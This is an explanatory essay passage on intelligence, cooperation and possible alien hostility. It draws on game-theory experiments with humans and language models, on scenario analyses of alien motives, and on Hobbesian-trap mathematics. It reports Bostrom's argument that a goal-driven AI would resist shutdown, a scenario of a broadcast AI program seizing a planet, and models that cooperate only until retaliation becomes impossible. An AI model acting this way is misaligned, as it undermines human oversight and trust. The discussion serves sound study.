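### Cooperation that pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) uses a version in which each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 50 instead of 48 if the other cooperates and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. But if both defect, each earns just over half of what they would have earned if both had cooperated.

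A selfish player should defect in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet only once and nobody will know what they did. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a laboratory experiment in which more intelligent players defected more often. The proposed explanation is that they are more likely to realize they are in an unusual situation where defecting has no consequences.

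The calculation changes when the game continues. Suppose that after each round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so that a pair can expect to play four rounds. Suppose also that your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for good. If you always cooperate, you can expect

4 × 48 = 192 points.

If you defect at once, you earn 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the three further rounds you can expect, which comes to

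50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points.

Defecting gains you 2 points immediately but loses you 67 overall. A completely selfish player who works this out will cooperate, but one who notices only that defecting earns 50 points now instead of 48 will defect. Better reasoning can therefore make people more cooperative without making them care more about each other. As with reciprocity, this works only if the players are likely enough to meet again.

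The economist Garett Jones (2008) looked for such an effect in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, which compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. For every extra 100 points in a university's average SAT score, its students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often. Jones thinks that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive. The result held in several statistical checks, but he had to use each university's average score rather than the players' own scores, and universities with high scores differ from others in many ways.

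Proto and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting students at one university, Warwick in England, by intelligence. The students took a test of visual puzzles and came back two days later to play. Those in the main experiment played with others of similar ability, though the experimenters didn't tell them so. They played for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each game and real money at stake. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 students took part.

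High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at around 40 per cent in the low-scoring groups, which earned less.

The cleverer students don't seem to have cooperated more simply because they were kinder, since kindness should have raised their cooperation in other conditions too. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both kinds of group cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. Cooperation can still be worthwhile in this version, but it is riskier. If your partner will either cooperate until you defect or always defect, cooperation is worth trying only when you think there is at least a 38 per cent chance that they will start by cooperating. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, that threshold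 falls to 16 per cent. They also asked the students whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups.

Much of the difference arose after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Low-scoring players were more likely to defect then, giving up a profitable arrangement for 2 points. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. When they ran a game called the stag hunt, in which nobody can gain by abandoning a cooperating partner, both kinds of group cooperated quickly and kept it up. Intelligence seems to have helped the students resist a small temptation that was against their own interests.

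### When one partner is cleverer

Humans and aliens would probably not be equally intelligent, so experiments that mix people of different abilities are a closer comparison. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg and put about half of them in mixed groups. In the first 20 games, high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 per cent more often than mixed groups, and low-scoring groups about 22 per cent less often. The mixed groups then caught up with the high-scoring ones, but the low-scoring groups stayed behind.

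The less able players therefore benefited from playing in mixed groups, and apparently learned to cooperate from the others. The more able players earned less than they did among themselves. They also became harsher, returning to cooperation less often after a partner had defected. This was probably sensible, because cooperating is riskier with a partner who makes more mistakes.

People also change their behaviour when they know how intelligent their partner is. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) reports that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because brighter players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, both players wanted to agree but preferred different agreements. The brighter players tried to force the one they preferred, but gave way when it would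 have left the other player much worse off than them. An alien civilisation that judged us to be slow or erratic might reasonably hesitate to rely on our promises, even if it had no wish to harm us.

In all these experiments, a player who was cheated could retaliate. If the weaker partner had no choice but to go on cooperating, a selfish player would earn 200 points over four rounds by defecting every time and 192 by cooperating. The same foresight that led the selfish player to cooperate with an equal would then lead it to exploit the weaker partner. The experiments are good evidence that clever creatures will cooperate with partners they need, but we can learn little from them about how such creatures would treat someone powerless.

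### Malevolent traits

Some psychologists have suspected that manipulating people requires intelligence. They usually study psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which they call the dark triad. Psychopaths lack remorse and empathy and are prone to antisocial behaviour. Machiavellians manipulate others and have no firm moral standards. Narcissists feel superior and try to dominate.

In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined the available studies and found no relation between the dark triad and intelligence. Michels's later meta-analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, reaches nearly the same conclusion.

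| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | Results combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 | 152 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 15 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 13 | 2,634 |

Only the correlation for psychopathy is distinguishable from zero, and it is tiny. If psychopathy and intelligence both follow a bell curve, and people count as psychopathic when their psychopathy score is at least two standard deviations above average, about 2.2 per cent of people of average intelligence would qualify. Among people one standard deviation above average in intelligence, about 1.9 per cent would.

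The psychopathy results varied a lot between studies, and Michels could explain little of the variation. When he combined the original data on 966 people from seven studies, the correlation was much stronger, at −0.32. But it was only about −0.1 in most of the seven, so differences between the samples probably explain part of the stronger correlation. He gives more weight to the full meta-analysis, which seems right.

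Different parts of psychopathy also relate differently to intelligence. More intelligent people scored slightly lower on impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal behaviour, but no differently on superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulation. A civilisation of impulsive criminals would probably struggle to cross interstellar space, so patient, calculating malevolence is the greater worry. Among humans, this kind of malevolence is neither more nor less common in clever people, but those who have it may still be more dangerous because they can make better plans.

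### Whether thinking longer makes people selfish

How intelligence affects cooperation is a separate question from how stopping to think affects it. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Players in this game can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. If there are four players and the pot doubles, each coin you pay in returns half a coin to every player, including you. The group does best when everyone pays, but each player does best by paying nothing.

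Rand and his colleagues concluded that people may be cooperative by intuition and become selfish on reflection. They suggested that we pick up cooperative habits in daily life, where helping others usually benefits us, and apply them in experiments where it doesn't. Thinking gives us time to notice the difference. On this theory, reflection leads to selfishness only where selfishness is to our advantage, which fits the results from repeated games. The theory also implies that aliens would have generous intuitions only if generosity normally benefited them in their daily lives.

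Critics questioned whether the effect was real. Rand's team had also forced some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait, because people who choose to answer quickly may differ from people who take their time. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues reported on 21 laboratories that had repeated this experiment. In the original data, players under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait, but in the replications they contributed 0.4 points less.

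Defenders of the theory can point out that about two thirds of the players under time pressure missed the deadline, and that among players who obeyed the time rules, those who had to hurry contributed about 10 points more. But people who can read the instructions and answer within ten seconds may be unusual in other ways, and leaving out everyone else undoes the random assignment that made the comparison fair. Experimenters have also tried to make people in dictator games rely on intuition by distracting, tiring or rushing them, and the average effect on giving is very close to zero.

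The critics have the stronger case. There is little reason to believe that thinking hard, by itself, makes a species either selfish or generous.

These human findings may not apply to aliens, because everyone tested belongs to one species, with the same evolved capacity for sympathy, guilt and gratitude, and grew up in a society that teaches cooperation. Participants' IQs in the Heidelberg experiment ranged from 76 to 127, a tiny span compared with the possible gap between us and an alien. A pattern within a species may also reverse between species. Large mammals such as elephants generally live longer than small ones such as mice, but large dog breeds die younger than small breeds. Similarly, more intelligent humans could be slightly more generous than other humans even if more intelligent species were no more generous than others.

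### Language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the only non-human reasoners that have played the same games. Developers train them to predict human text and then to be useful assistants. Some, called reasoning models, are also trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Early models were fairly cooperative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three of them cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at least as often as a typical human.

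Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning changes this. In a single-round public goods game with four players, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when they made it reason in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58 per cent. They then compared four pairs of models, each with a standard model and a reasoning model from the same developer. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

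| Standard model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost every time with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended thinking. Defecting is the textbook answer for a selfish player in a single round, so o1 may merely have been better at finding that answer.

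o1's behavior in the repeated games is harder to excuse in this way. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Unlike the clever students at Warwick, o1 did not learn to cooperate in repeated games. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

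In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini averaging 5.4 tokens and o1-preview 9.2.

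The results support Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, but they don't show that more reasoning always reduces it. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But nearly 30 per cent of its players at the high setting contributed little or nothing. Its average payoff was 37 tokens, less than the 40 everyone would have received if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

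A later, larger comparison makes it doubtful that reasoning is the main cause. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models were similar in how well they coordinated and how competitively they played, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play only once. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

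Anthropic's four most capable models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for its two cheaper ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also cooperated far more than the company's smaller GPT-5 models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ability itself made models selfish. But newer models were not reliably more cooperative. Across successive generations, cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models and fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models.

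Models that otherwise looked alike behaved differently in the tenth and last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer punish it. Its cooperation in the first nine rounds could easily have been mistaken for goodwill. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. It had nothing further to gain by cooperating, so it may have been following something like a rule of fairness. Affonso acknowledges that it may instead have failed to reason backwards from the end of the game.

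These results fit the orthogonality thesis, which holds that ability can vary separately from goals. But a model's choices in a simple game are weak evidence of its goals, if it has any. Non-reasoning models sometimes fail to cooperate even when cooperation is plainly best for everyone. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models on the harmony game, in which each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. The models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, so they may have been matching familiar patterns rather than weighing the payoffs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes a similar problem in some other games, where repeated runs of the same model gave very different results when it did not reason explicitly. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, even when it could see none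 of the earlier rounds and so could not have been reciprocating.

Language models are also less independent of us than an alien would be. They learn from human writing, which includes novels about loyalty, sermons on charity and textbooks that explain why a rational player should defect. Their developers then train them to be helpful. Whether a model shares its tokens or keeps them, it may be reproducing what it learned from people.

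Tests of language models may be more relevant to a postbiological universe, in which machines have replaced the species that built them. The large differences between models from different developers suggest that such machines' behaviour could depend heavily on how their makers trained them. Another species' machines would have learned from different writings, and their makers may not have wanted them to help anyone else.

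## Motives that could lead an alien civilisation to harm humanity

A highly intelligent civilisation whose members cooperate with each other can still have a reason to harm us. Listing possible reasons won't tell us how common they are, but we can ask which ones still make sense despite the obvious objections, such as that the stars are too far apart and that Earth has nothing worth the trip.

Baum and colleagues attempted such a list in their broad scenario analysis, which drew on the scientific literature and fiction. They defined contact as anything through which an ETI affects humanity, even a signal that we merely overhear.

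In the beneficial scenarios, we learn that we are not alone, or the aliens teach us science or how to avoid destroying ourselves. We could even gain from a failed attack by taking apart the weapons left behind. In the neutral scenarios, the aliens stay hidden or are more trouble than they are worth, like the stranded crew in the film *District 9*, who end up in a permanent refugee camp. In the harmful scenarios, they hurt us on purpose or by accident.

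Baum and colleagues' overview contains about three times as many harmful scenarios as beneficial ones, but we can't infer from this which kind is likelier. Suppose there are 15 harmful scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each and five beneficial ones with a 10 per cent chance each. Contact would then be more than three times as likely to help us (50 per cent) as to harm us (15 per cent). They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios or estimate how good or bad each would be. They offer the list as training because they think people who have thought through many scenarios will recognise a real one sooner, even if the details differ.

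### Wanting something from us

A selfish civilisation would harm us whenever it expected to gain by doing so. Baum and colleagues suggest that it might eat us, enslave us, keep us as pets or make us mine raw materials. Sagan wondered whether humans have some rare talent that we don't know about, recalling a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane about the seals we keep because they can balance balls on their noses.

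Most of these motives look weak. Aliens might get no nourishment from us, because many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms and their bodies might need the opposite forms from ours. They would also have little need for human labour, since a civilisation that can cross interstellar space can presumably build machines that dig better than people.

Amusement is harder to dismiss as a motive, because humans, unlike iron, are found only here. But aliens might get more amusement from watching us than from capturing us. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, points out that a selfish civilisation could leave us alone, or enjoy our existence as we enjoy visiting a zoo. He doesn't think we could count on trading with it, any more than chickens can count on trading with us.

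### Resources and security

A civilisation could be dangerous even if it wanted nothing from humans in particular. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever they were built to do, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom developed the idea in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve if the agent survives and has more energy and materials, so agents with very different final goals would tend to share the instrumental goals of surviving and acquiring resources.

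Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would resist being switched off, because there would then be fewer paperclips, and it might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, including us. The danger from instrumental goals, such as survival and gathering resources, depends on whether the final goal can ever be satisfied. A hermit whose one goal is to finish a poem needs only a limited supply of food and paper.

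One possible motive is resources. Counterbalance's *Hostile?* describes a 2010 documentary in which Hawking imagined aliens living in "massive ships" after using up everything on their home planet. The usual objection is that the journey would use far more resources than it brought back. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about what a large power station generates in five days, and the ship must also slow down at the other end, so a material like iron would not be worth shipping.

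Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, add that aliens capable of interstellar travel could use uninhabited star systems to make anything Earth has. They also doubt that an invasion would come this century, since a fleet equally likely to arrive at any point in Earth's history would have about a one in 40 million chance of doing so.

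These objections are convincing against the idea of raiders who carry resources home, but much less so against settlers, who use what they find on the spot. The paperclip machine's goal doesn't depend on where the paperclips are, so it has no need to ship anything back. The abundance of other planets also doesn't protect us from a civilisation that wants them all. If the galaxy has 200 billion stars, a civilisation that picks 1,000 of them at random has a one in 200 million chance of picking the Sun, while one that picks half of them has a one in two chance.

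The timing argument also assumes that the visitors' arrival is unrelated to human activity. If they came in response to our signals, or had been waiting nearby for a technological species to appear, their arrival now would not be a coincidence.

Baum and colleagues think that a civilisation which tries to grow exponentially will probably exhaust its resources and collapse. The civilisations that last should therefore be those that have learned to live within the limits of their resources, and these would have less need of ours. But Baum and colleagues also allow for a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it can without collapsing and would probably destroy us if we got in its way.

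Distance protects us even less against aliens who want only to destroy us. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a calculation that a one-tonne object travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would strike with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal. Launching it would take at least as much energy as humanity uses in a year. The Sun emits that much in under two millionths of a second, so a civilisation that had harnessed a star could launch a great many of them.

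Sending a message would take even less energy. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a broadcast that promises advanced technology and includes instructions for building a computer and running a program on it. The program is an AI that takes over the planet and sends the same message to other planets. Turchin and Denkenberger rank this danger well above invasion. The attack would only work if people followed the instructions, but someone among eight billion people might be curious enough to run the program.

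### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, thinks that advanced aliens would be dangerous, though he accepts that nobody would cross the galaxy for metal. He assumes that we can know nothing about their final goals, so he reasons from the instrumental goals of self-preservation and resources. A civilisation that could recycle its materials and mine the planets around its own star would need little matter from elsewhere. It would instead want information from other stars, since information weighs almost nothing.

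Lane argues that even a backward planet could supply plenty of useful information. The inventor of Velcro got the idea from burdock seeds that stuck to his coat, and the inhabitants of a planet without hooked seeds might never have thought of it. Aliens might also value our music, our history and the evidence we provide about how societies develop.

He imagines two groups within the civilisation. The Defenders care mainly about survival, and want to find any species that might one day threaten them. The Explorers want to learn as much as possible. The two groups could agree to stay hidden and send out probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. Starting near the centre of the galaxy and travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the probes could spread through its disc in about five million years. They would watch each inhabited planet and collect information until the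 inhabitants became too advanced for this to be safe, and the aliens would then destroy them.

On this theory, we are alive because we are interesting and not yet dangerous. It improves on the usual invasion story by explaining how a civilisation could ignore our metals and still kill us. But Lane sets final goals aside too quickly. He thinks they are unlikely to affect us unless they expressly involve less advanced civilisations, yet he also uses the example of Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would turn us into paperclips even though its goal doesn't involve us.

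His case for killing us is also weaker than his case for watching us. He quotes Dick Cheney, then the American vice president, who said in 2001 that a 1 per cent chance of scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon should be treated as a certainty. But an attack on us might have a 1 per cent chance of revealing the attackers to someone stronger. If they treated both risks as certain, Cheney's rule would tell them to attack and not to attack. Lane also expects the aliens to try to control our most advanced weapons. If they could do that, they might not need to kill us, and they could go on collecting information. (Attacks motivated by mutual fear raise further problems, which belong to game theory.)

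Lane infers that aliens are probably already active on or near Earth. He admits there is no decisive evidence of this, but says they would be very good at hiding. He proposes testing whether the unexplained sightings that are hardest to dismiss match the behaviour he predicts, such as avoiding cities. A match would be weak support, since there could be ordinary reasons why sightings in remote places are the hardest to explain.

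### Indifference

An indifferent civilisation could kill us during an unrelated project. Baum and colleagues compare this to humans destroying a species' habitat and sometimes learning of the species only after it has gone extinct.

Abundant resources elsewhere give us little protection from an indifferent civilisation. It would have no special reason to come to Earth, but also no reason to avoid Earth if we happened to be on its route. A civilisation that cared about us even slightly would be much safer for us. Suppose a civilisation surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of structures that collect a star's light. According to Baum, Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation. Leaving us our sunlight would therefore take about 0.00000005 per cent of the swarm's energy, plus the trouble of leaving gaps, but an entirely indifferent civilisation would not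 give up even that much.

Even a kindly civilisation could harm us by accident. It could build an AI that escaped its control, or ruin part of the galaxy in a physics experiment. Baum and colleagues also worry that visitors might bring diseases to which we have no immunity. Turchin and Denkenberger think this unlikely, because small probes are more plausible visitors than large crewed ships and because alien biology may be incompatible with ours.

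Biological incompatibility would probably protect us from alien infections, but it could make some invasive organisms more harmful. If an alien organism could live on sunlight, water and minerals, and nothing on Earth could digest it, it might crowd out the plants that we and other animals eat. Baum and colleagues note that it might equally well occupy a niche that no Earth organism uses and do no damage. In any case, aliens who send only messages can't infect us.

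### Conquest or punishment as a duty

A civilisation that considered conquest a duty might not weigh the resources it used against what it gained, so the objection that conquest would take too many resources might not apply. Baum and colleagues mention evangelism as a possible motive, comparing it to the spread of Christianity and Islam. If a doctrine required every thinking creature to submit, an empty planet could not replace ours, however rich it was, because it would have nobody to convert.

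A belief in retribution could be just as dangerous. Some aliens might believe that anyone who causes great suffering deserves to suffer in return. If they learned that humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, they might well put us on trial out of concern for those animals.

Lane considers it unlikely that religious belief would lead to interstellar colonisation, though he doesn't explain why. One reason might be that doctrines tend to split or soften over the thousands of years it could take. But Bostrom lists preserving one's final goals among the instrumental goals that most agents share. An agent that wants everyone converted has a reason to make sure that its successors want this too, and machines that copy themselves exactly might pass on that goal more reliably than any church has.

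Even if such doctrines are rare, their followers might be the aliens we are most likely to meet. If 99 civilisations stay at home and one sends missionaries to 1,000 inhabited planets, every planet that has alien visitors will have missionaries. However, the same reasoning applies to any doctrine that makes its followers travel, and some of those followers might travel to cure diseases.

Aliens who wanted to punish or threaten us could do worse than kill us. Some writers study suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says malevolent or retributive agents could cause such suffering if they gained control of powerful technology. It says a civilisation could also cause it without cruel intent, for example by exploiting other minds for its computations or spreading wildlife through space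 without considering whether the animals suffer. The Center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that humans could cause such suffering too, by colonising space.

The forum essay *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists, without endorsing, the argument that a human civilisation in space might lead to more suffering than other civilisations would because "conflicts may target our values". For example, an enemy that knew we cared about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless we gave in. The same threat would be useless against a civilisation that cared only about paperclips. Compassion might therefore make a war between civilisations crueller, though it doesn't make such a war more likely.

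The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that space colonies would live in perpetual fear of being destroyed. In reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that s-risks belong in any discussion of our future in space, but calls his Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there.

### Harm for the general good

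Even a universalist civilisation, which would value our good as much as its own, might harm us. Among humans, people who count everyone's happiness equally usually favour peace, because conflict makes nearly everyone less happy. Baum and colleagues point out that this depends on humans being much alike. Aliens might be so different from us that they could increase total happiness by getting rid of us.

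Suppose a universalist civilisation wants as much happiness as possible, no matter who has it, and that Earth is the last usable planet within its reach. Earth supports 8 billion humans with 5 units of happiness each. The same resources would support 20 billion aliens with 6 units each, and killing us would cause suffering equal to 10 billion units. The table compares the aliens' choices, in billions of units.

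| Choice | Human happiness | Alien happiness | Suffering caused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth as it is | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Kill the humans and settle Earth | 0 | 120 | −10 | 110 |

Aliens who want to maximise total happiness should kill humanity if they would get more happiness out of the same planet. This would be true even if they didn't hate humans and counted a unit of human happiness for exactly as much as a unit of their own.

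The aliens should also consider sharing Earth. If they could keep all 8 billion of us equally happy on a tenth of its resources, and used the rest themselves, the total would be 40 + 108 = 148, so sharing would be better than killing us. If humans need so little, the whole planet could support 80 billion of us, with a total of 400, so the aliens should even give up their own places to make room for more humans. Killing us is better than sharing only if we need more than about 42 per cent of the resources. It is some comfort that a very capable civilisation would probably have many ways to accommodate us.

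In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Baum (2010) argues that the outcome of an encounter depends on whether the two civilisations value the same things, need the same resources, and are equally efficient at producing what they value, and on whether one can destroy the other. They might fight, cooperate or ignore each other, or one might sacrifice itself. They might even race to be the first to commit suicide, if we valued happiness and found that the aliens were better at producing it, while they valued flourishing ecosystems and found that we were better at producing those. Baum admits that this may sound absurd but says that it follows from certain basic ethical theories. We could take it as a reason to reject those theories, but we can't be sure that aliens would.

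A universalist civilisation might value something other than happiness. It might want to remove all life from Earth if it valued undisturbed, lifeless landscapes, or only humans if it valued ecosystems. Some humans have argued that nature would be better off without people, although the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement proposes only that we stop having children. Baum replies that humans could one day carry ecosystems to other planets, so wiping us out would be a mistake for anyone who valued ecosystems everywhere. Aliens that could spread ecosystems themselves would need our help less.

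Even a civilisation that valued other civilisations could decide to destroy us to protect the rest. Suppose that it knows of 200 others and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that we will one day destroy them all. The expected loss from sparing us is two civilisations, and destroying us would lose only one. Baum and colleagues suggest that such aliens might notice the carbon dioxide building up in our atmosphere and conclude that we are expanding recklessly. They recommend limiting our emissions partly for this reason, though they acknowledge that there may be much stronger reasons.

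That recommendation is hard to take seriously as a defence against aliens. Light carrying evidence of our industrial emissions has travelled less than 300 light years, and a stronger civilisation could warn or restrain us instead of killing us. Aliens who destroy others on suspicion would also be a proven danger, so by their own reasoning a third civilisation should destroy them. Still, they might not notice the inconsistency, or might think nobody was strong enough to destroy them.

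The weakest step in the argument is from giving everyone's welfare equal weight to seeking the greatest total welfare. A civilisation could care about everyone equally and still refuse to kill one innocent person to make room for three happier ones. Kant's followers would refuse, and so would most other people. The abundance of empty planets would help if the civilisation stopped once it had enough, but one that wanted the greatest total would still gain by using our planet more efficiently after it had filled all the empty ones. We would be safer with easily satisfied aliens who cared about us a little than with insatiable aliens who cared about everyone equally. Altruism towards everyone therefore doesn't guarantee our safety without something else, such as a rule against killing.

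### The most aggressive faction

In all these scenarios, a civilisation acts with a single will. Baum and colleagues note that if an alien population were divided, several factions from the same planet might contact us with different aims, or a change of leadership might turn a friendly encounter hostile.

This matters because it takes only one faction to attack. Suppose that 100 factions are able to reach us and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is

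1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,

or about 63 per cent, even though 99 out of 100 factions are peaceful on average. A helpful faction could also act alone, but if another faction had already destroyed us, there would be nobody left to help. To judge how dangerous a divided civilisation is, we would therefore need to know about its most aggressive members as well as its typical ones.

The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, since factions are not independent. Peaceful ones can police the others, as governments on Earth prevent most private citizens from starting wars. But policing would be difficult if a single faction could launch a deadly weapon or lived in a colony 50 light years from the nearest government. Turchin and Denkenberger use the same reasoning when they say that even a small fraction of "rationally hostile" civilisations may be enough to threaten us. But they expect fewer than one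 civilisation per galaxy, in which case there may be nobody close enough to attack us.

Brin gives examples from human history in which a few local hotheads, or one unscrupulous European trader, started a war that cautious chiefs had tried to avoid. He also warns that the first aliens we hear from may be unlike the rest and may have reasons not to tell us so. We might think we were talking to a council of elders when we were talking to a dictator or an alienated teenager. Aliens could make the same mistake about us, since two people composed one of the messages humans have sent.

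## Conflict between civilisations that fear each other: the game theory

Two civilisations that want nothing from each other and would both prefer peace may still fight if each fears the other. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of being about to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first.

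Writers call this a Hobbesian trap, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who counted fear among the main causes of violence where there is no government. As far as we know, there is no government between the stars, so the trap might apply there too.

### When striking first is the better choice

Suppose civilisations A and B have just discovered each other, and each must choose whether to strike or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative chances of survival for each, in per cent, with A's first.

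| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 100, 100 | 10, 90 |
| A strikes | 90, 10 | 40, 40 |

In this game, a civilisation that strikes a peaceful neighbour has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving, because some of its victims might live to retaliate. So neither side gains by attacking a neighbour that waits, which makes the game a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, explains that a prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect, while a stag hunt has two. Here, both sides wait in one equilibrium and both strike in the other, and in either case neither would do better by changing its choice alone.

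Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will strike. If A waits, its chance of surviving is

100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p,

and if it strikes, its chance is

90(1 − p) + 40p = 90 − 50p.

Striking is better when 90 − 50p is greater than 100 − 90p, that is, when p is above 1/4. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will attack, it should strike, even though it thinks B will probably wait.

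More generally, let G be what a civilisation loses by attacking a peaceful neighbour (here 100 − 90 = 10), and let L be what it loses by waiting when the neighbour attacks (here 40 − 10 = 30). Striking is better when

p > G/(G + L).

Anything that makes a surprise attack less deadly raises this threshold. If shelters gave each civilisation a 35 per cent chance of surviving such an attack, L would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to two in three.

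The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk-dominant if, roughly, it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetrical two-player game like this one, we can test for it by assuming that the other side is equally likely to strike or wait. A would then have a 65 per cent chance of surviving if it struck and a 55 per cent chance if it waited. War is therefore risk-dominant, although both sides would be better off with peace. War is still not inevitable. The students at Warwick quickly learned to cooperate in a stag hunt, but they could play again after a mistake, and a civilisation that trusts the wrong neighbour may not survive to do so.

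Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is aggressive by nature, which is below the threshold, and a 10 per cent chance that a peaceful B would attack out of fear. The total chance of attack is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent, which is above the threshold, so A should strike. If B can follow this reasoning, it will expect an attack and strike too, even if it is peaceful.

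Kindness makes the trap harder to fall into. Suppose A minds destroying another civilisation as much as losing 10 percentage points of its own chance of survival. Subtracting 10 from both of A's payoffs for striking raises the threshold from one in four to one in two. If A's reluctance were worth more than 30 points, it would not strike first even if it were certain that B was about to attack. Modest altruism towards outsiders could therefore make a large difference, provided the other side knew about it.

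### The dark forest

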